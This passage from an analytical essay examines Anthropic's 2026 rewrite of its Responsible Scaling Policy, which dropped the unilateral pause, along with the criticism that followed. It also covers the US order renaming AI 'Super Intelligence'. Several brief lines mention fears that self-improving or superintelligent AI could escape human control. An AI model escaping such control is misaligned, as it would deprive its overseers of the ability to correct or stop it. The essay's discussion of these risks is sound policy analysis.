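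| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Pause or delay | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause or delay | No promise to delay, but Anthropic must publish its reasons for going ahead |

Several companies are now close to each other at the frontier, so the third situation is probably the most likely. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

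In return, the company promised to publish more. Every three to six months, it will issue a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify those dangers. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving safeguards, but Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments". Independent experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. These reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. About once a year, a third party will check whether the company has followed its procedures.

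Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are out before such trials end. The federal government had done little about AI safety. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. A RAND report had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

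That last reason is weaker than it looks, because a company that promises to pause until it meets a standard has promised a long pause if nobody can yet meet it. METR accepted this in 2023, when it wrote that a policy might commit a developer to an indefinite pause in the most dangerous cases.

So the case for the change rests mainly on what rivals might do. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. This is a serious argument, but METR had suggested that a developer could keep its pledge and add an exception for when its rivals' conduct had become too dangerous. To use the exception, the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen",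 so it could have waited to make the change.

The new policy keeps part of METR's idea. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models pose similar ones. If it uses the rivals' risks to justify going ahead, its board and the trust that helps choose the board must both approve. But the old policy would have ruled out going ahead.

Withdrawing the pledge was more honest than keeping one the company no longer expected to honour, but the name stayed the same. Even Campos's "Voluntary Safety Commitments" would now be too generous a name for the roadmap, since its goals are not commitments.

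Anthropic lists four further versions of its policy between April and July 2026. The July edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the same main sections, including the appendix on competitors.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The first big outside assessment after the rewrite was fairly favourable to Anthropic. In July the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded nine companies on safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 points, and led five of the six categories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. No company got an A in any category. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) put OpenAI ahead on risk assessment, partly because it used a wider range of tests. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalised developers who let others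 download and adapt their models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated the retreat from safety pledges as an industry-wide problem, so Anthropic's rivals were criticised too, even though they had chosen other names for their policies.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, was much harsher. It came out on 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's initial public offering, and calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

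Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reports that the organisers cited the February revision and the loss of the unilateral pause. They also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories included people who want to stop AI development and people who want to speed it up. Steven Pinker, who named the euphemism treadmill, signed, as did the chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which had ranked Anthropic the safest of nine companies in July. Their signing did not necessarily contradict that ranking, because the top-ranked company may still be unsafe.

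The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic published the new policy in full and explained it in a long announcement. But the announcement never uses the word "pause", and it presents the change as separating the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. Readers who did not know the old policy could easily have missed what had been removed.

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive addressed the same charges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He denied that his strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He said the aim was to show that responsible practices were possible and to spread them through competition for staff and customers. He admitted that being ahead also speeds up the field, but thought the company's record justified the strategy, since it had several times given up revenue or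 part of its lead.

He also wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise to stop is also unilateral, but it is much looser than the 2023 one because it depends on what the company's leaders believe rather than on tests and safeguards the company had written down beforehand.

### From "scaling" to "pacing"

Amodei's essay uses a newer word, "pacing". In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei took up the word that autumn. Like "scaling", it implies that development will continue, and he still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". But a company that talks about "pacing" at least concedes that AI could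 advance too fast, and does so without praising itself.

He proposed a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he described two ways of controlling the pace. The government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research or, as he preferred, stop them from training and releasing new models until they had matching safeguards.

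That is very close to the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, except that the law would impose it on everyone. This fits the reason the company gave for dropping it, since rivals can't overtake during a pause that also binds them. It is unclear whether Congress will agree. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats, who are more supportive of regulation, take control of both houses in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that a bill could still meet resistance from the White House.

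Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. Johnson reports that it postponed the release of its newest model by six weeks because its classifiers were not good enough, and may postpone it again in January. It also limited its own staff's use of the model, and gave METR and two other organisations "employee-like access" to its models. It will try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train the next one. Amodei's law would extend that wait to perhaps 60 to 90 days.

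The 2023 policy was meant to produce postponements like this one, which happened without the pledge. This is good evidence that Anthropic will still accept some delay, but six weeks is a mild test. Nobody knows what the company would do if a rival were about to release something better and the safeguards needed another year.

### The same name for a different promise

The renamed technologies kept their hazards under new names, whereas "responsible scaling" kept its name for three years while the promise behind it changed. That makes it easier to tell what people were objecting to. In 2023, when the pledge was in place, Campos objected to both the name and the policy. In 2026 the critics mostly did not object to the name. The November statement attacks "safety branding" in general but never mentions "responsible scaling", and the organisers' more specific charge was about the missing pause.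 They could have made the same charge against a policy called "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

This fits the third prediction, that critics will hold the owner of an evaluative name to it but the name alone will do the owner little harm. As with BP's production target, a specific pledge was more useful to critics than the general word. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Anthropic's share sale, the day after the statement appeared, still raised more than $81 billion, the most ever. That doesn't prove the criticism cost Anthropic nothing, because nobody knows what the sale would have raised without it. Some investors may also have preferred a company that was less likely to pause.

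There is little evidence that the name softened criticism. The policy won support from people worried about AI, but Hubinger and Christiano supported it because of what it required. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice when those recruits told them why they had chosen Anthropic. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and his claim is also about what the company did rather than the policy's name.

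Whether people were right to trust the name depends on what they take "responsible" to mean. The July index supports the meaning "more careful than most competitors", but no outside check has shown the risk to be acceptably low, and Anthropic itself says that its biological tests cannot settle the matter. The February revision moved the policy from that stronger meaning towards the weaker one by making some of its promises depend on what competitors do, a change that readers could not have seen from the title alone.

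The revision also fits the fourth prediction, that changing a definition affects official scrutiny more than changing a word, although here the company writes its own rules. Outsiders can now read more about Anthropic's risks, but they can hold it to fewer commitments. None of them can refuse permission for a model, a power that the sixth prediction treats as important for well-placed trust. The chief executive and another company officer make the final decision in most cases, and company insiders help decide whether a report needs outside review.

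For the legal duties that California now places on frontier developers, Anthropic has a separate document. It is called the Frontier Compliance Framework.

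## "Super Intelligence": a government renames AI

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or "SI", but left its legal definition unchanged. This was closer to a pure change of name than most of the earlier cases, and the reverse of what Anthropic did when it kept the name of its scaling policy but changed the promise. But "superintelligence" already meant something else, which some politicians want to ban.

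### From a complaint to an executive order

Trump had disliked the name "artificial intelligence" for more than a year. In July 2025 he said "I can't stand it" about the name, but called the technology "pure genius" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). That December he suggested "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence.

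Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents would say "Super Intelligence", which had not been one of the three options. He said the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake and it is not fake" (Walker, 2026, *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"*). He then held another vote, in which "super" beat "superior" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The voters were the president's own followers and could not vote for the old name, so the result doesn't show that the public wanted a change.

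Trump signed the order a week after the speech, surrounded by technology executives. The same day, leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Lawler, 2026, *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

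Lawler thinks the new name is part of an effort to calm the public backlash against AI and data centres, which worried leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley. Trump's advisers had also warned him that distrust of AI could lose Republicans votes in the midterm elections. But Trump's complaint in July 2025 suggests that he also disliked the word itself. He may have had both motives, and the backlash would explain the timing.

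In the UN speech, Trump also accused people who warn about AI of once renaming "global warming" as "climate change" because the planet was cooling. The planet was warming, and the advice to say "climate change" came from Luntz, a Republican. Trump evidently thinks his opponents rename things to escape awkward facts.

### What the order requires

Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to use the new term, as far as the law permits, in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. It also says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms wherever the order applies.

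The executive order does not change the wording of existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order does not change which technologies federal law covers.

The order defines Super Intelligence the way federal law already defines artificial intelligence, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. This definition includes programs that recommend films.

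The term may get a new legal definition. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one. He also had to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. His proposal will have no legal force unless Congress passes it. In December, Giella still explained the term using the borrowed definition.

Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that companies have to work with two vocabularies until the law changes. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, has asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention centres. A company that bids for the work may find "SI" in the federal request and "AI" in the state laws, industry standards and insurance policies that apply to the same software. The company would be unwise to assume that the new word exempts it from any of these.

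### The older meaning of "superintelligence"

Before the order, "superintelligence" usually meant a hypothetical intellect well beyond human ability. Some companies used the word to name a goal. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes a system that would go "far beyond human-level performance across all conceivable activities". Others used it in warnings, as when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

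Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed a third usage, reserving "SI" for a frontier language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it. The table shows how much the three usages differ.

| System | Trump's order | Older meaning | Lieu's usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that recommends films | Yes | No | No |
| A leading language model, better than most people at many tasks but not all | Yes | No | Only if it is close to the bar |
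| A future language model that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The official term, "Super Intelligence," is two capitalized words, and the older term, "superintelligence," is one lowercase word. They differ only slightly in print and sound the same in speech. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" in a press release after the order. The summary above Dickey's article makes the same mistake, although the article is about the importance of keeping terms apart.

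In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A reader who knew only the order's definition would think the ban covered film recommendation systems. This confusion should matter least in a statute, because such a bill would almost certainly define "superintelligence" and courts would apply that definition.

The renaming matters more where people use the word without defining it. Someone may decline to sign a petition against superintelligence because they think it targets every chatbot, and an official who wants to dismiss the petition can say that it does. Diplomats could have similar trouble, because in September a State Department official told American diplomats to replace all references to "Artificial Intelligence" in their documents and positions. If another country then proposes a treaty to limit superintelligence, American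 diplomats will be using almost the same word for all AI, including spam filters. Translation may make this worse, since both terms would normally be *Superintelligenz* in German, for example.

The overlap can also make a speaker seem to promise more than he intended. Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in". If the term is read in its older sense, he was promising to encourage what worries Wang. Walker could not establish whether Trump meant that sense, because the White House did not reply. By December, Trump was a little more cautious, saying that the technology "might be too super" at times.

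### Is the new name more accurate?

The order argues that today's technology far exceeds what people imagined when they first spoke of artificial intelligence, and that it now amplifies human ingenuity as well as imitating it. According to Stanciuc, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the old name implies the technology merely copies human thought. John McCarthy chose that name in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College.

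This argument has some merit. "Artificial" can mean either man-made or fake, and the best current systems exceed anything a reader of McCarthy's proposal could have expected. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Giella that the new term reflects where the technology is already heading. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also defended the term in an October interview with Bloomberg.

But these arguments apply only to the most capable systems, and the order renames all AI. Zidkia, who defends the name, also concedes that it describes where AI is heading. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the name more aspirational than accurate. As for "artificial", Lawler observes that most Americans already believe AI is real, which is why it worries them. If few people think the technology is fake, a new name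 has little misunderstanding to correct.

Others doubt that the name will work even if it is accurate. In eNCA's report on the rebrand, experts thought it unlikely to win over a sceptical public. History partly supports them. As Herbert Simon expected, the old name has been hard to get rid of, and a Google Scholar search for it now returns about 7.4 million results, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Trump Order Renames "Artificial Intelligence" as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). But the new name could still catch on because the federal government is a very large customer. One of Lawler's sources pointed to "Gulf of America", Trump's new name for the Gulf of Mexico, which many oil executives adopted.

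### Who says "SI"?

Huang was the most enthusiastic early adopter of the new name. He calls data centres "super intelligence factories". When he said "AI" by mistake at the White House, he corrected himself and added, "I am going to get good at this." Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Mark Zuckerberg used "Super Intelligence" on Meta's third-quarter earnings call, though he had long used "superintelligence" in Meta's branding.

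In private, companies were less committed. Some told Lawler that they generally supported the change and would say "SI" when they met the president or worked with the federal government. Others did not expect the term to catch on outside those settings. This suggests that companies are using the name to please the president rather than because they believe it will reassure customers.

Agencies have mostly complied, with lapses. The State Department extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but left legal language and historical records unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they may see both terms. The Pentagon used the old term when it announced a project the day after the order. The Department of Energy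 announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence", but half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their names.

Trump has pressured people who keep the old name. He called them "the enemy", and in late October he criticised *The Wall Street Journal* for not using the new one. He also pledged to remove "artificial intelligence" from relevant documents, but did not make clear whether he meant documents outside the federal government (EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban 'AI' Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026)). On 13 November, after a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the country, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, possibly as a joke.

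California refused the new name from the start, and on 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", whatever the federal government called it. On 1 December Lieu guaranteed that Congress would not adopt "SI" as a general term once his party takes control in the new year.

This is backlash in the strict sense, because Newsom's order and much of the mockery on social media concern the name itself. It is also new in that Trump treats the choice of word as a test of loyalty, whereas BNFL never called anyone an enemy for saying "Windscale". People may therefore learn more from a speaker's choice of word about the speaker's politics than about the technology.

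### What the polls can show

YouGov asked Americans about the two names in a poll dated 28 September, the week of the order. Lawler reports, without giving a sample size, that 53% considered "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". The other 38% chose neither.

A preference between names does not measure trust in the technology. Someone might prefer "artificial intelligence" because it is familiar, or because the president dislikes it, and still trust the technology as much as someone who prefers the new name. The poll shows that few people wanted the change, but it does not show how they would respond to a product or law that used the new term.

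Polls on AI itself are not much more help. In the October survey, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Respondents answered after the order, but other events that autumn could also have influenced them. In September, for example, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that they did not fully understand systems that were rapidly getting smarter. Only a wording experiment could isolate the effect of the name.

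Such an experiment would be simple. One group would answer questions about "artificial intelligence", another about "Super Intelligence" and a third about "superintelligence", with none of the terms defined. The third group would show whether people can tell the official name from the older word. The questions should cover whether companies need outside safety tests and whether respondents would accept a data centre nearby, since the government and the companies want that kind of approval.

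With 1,000 people in each group and answers split about evenly, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be:

1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

That is precise enough to detect the ten-point change that would refute the fifth prediction, which is that a new name moves firm opinions by a few points at most. Reliably detecting an effect of two or three points would take several thousand people in each group. Researchers should also report the results by party. If Republicans respond well to the new name and Democrats respond badly, the average change could be close to zero even though the name changed many answers.

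### The predictions after ten weeks

After ten weeks, it is too early to judge any of the predictions, but it is possible to see which ones can be tested against the order.

The first prediction is that a name will last if it removes a false fear. This hardly applies here, because people worry about their jobs, data centres and losing control of AI, and the word "artificial" did not cause any of those worries. How long the official name lasts will also be poor evidence of whether it worked. A later president could withdraw the order even if the public had adopted "SI", or keep it out of indifference.

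Mullin's briefing suggests how the second prediction, that a serious accident will spoil a new name, might come true. He said officials could not yet rule anything out. If they had traced the failure to an AI system, millions of stranded passengers would have heard a cabinet secretary link the new name to the failure in its first hours.

"Super" is an evaluative name, but it praises the technology's ability rather than anyone's conduct, so critics have less to hold the government to than "responsible scaling" gave them. They can still mock an "SI" system that makes silly mistakes. They can also point out that a president who calls AI warnings a hoax has adopted a name suggesting that machines could surpass us.

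The fourth prediction, that definitions affect official scrutiny more than names do, is the most worth tracking. So far, the order has changed only the name, and federal scrutiny continues. The government's Super Intelligence Task Force recently issued guidance on how companies should comply with the law.

Kratsios's definition could matter far more. Wiley Rein expects it to draw on his September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he supported testing models but opposed new international bodies that might constrain innovation. The firm thinks the definition could affect several statutes, including the authority for federal work on AI standards. If Congress narrowed the present definition to systems of exceptional ability, any statute that relies on it would stop covering ordinary software that screens job applicants or benefit claims, much as refined sugar escaped the "bioengineered"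 label. A broad definition would leave those statutes as they are.

The order gives no independent body the power to inspect a model, refuse permission for it or publish findings about it. The sixth prediction therefore implies that the new name gives the public no better grounds for deciding whom to trust.
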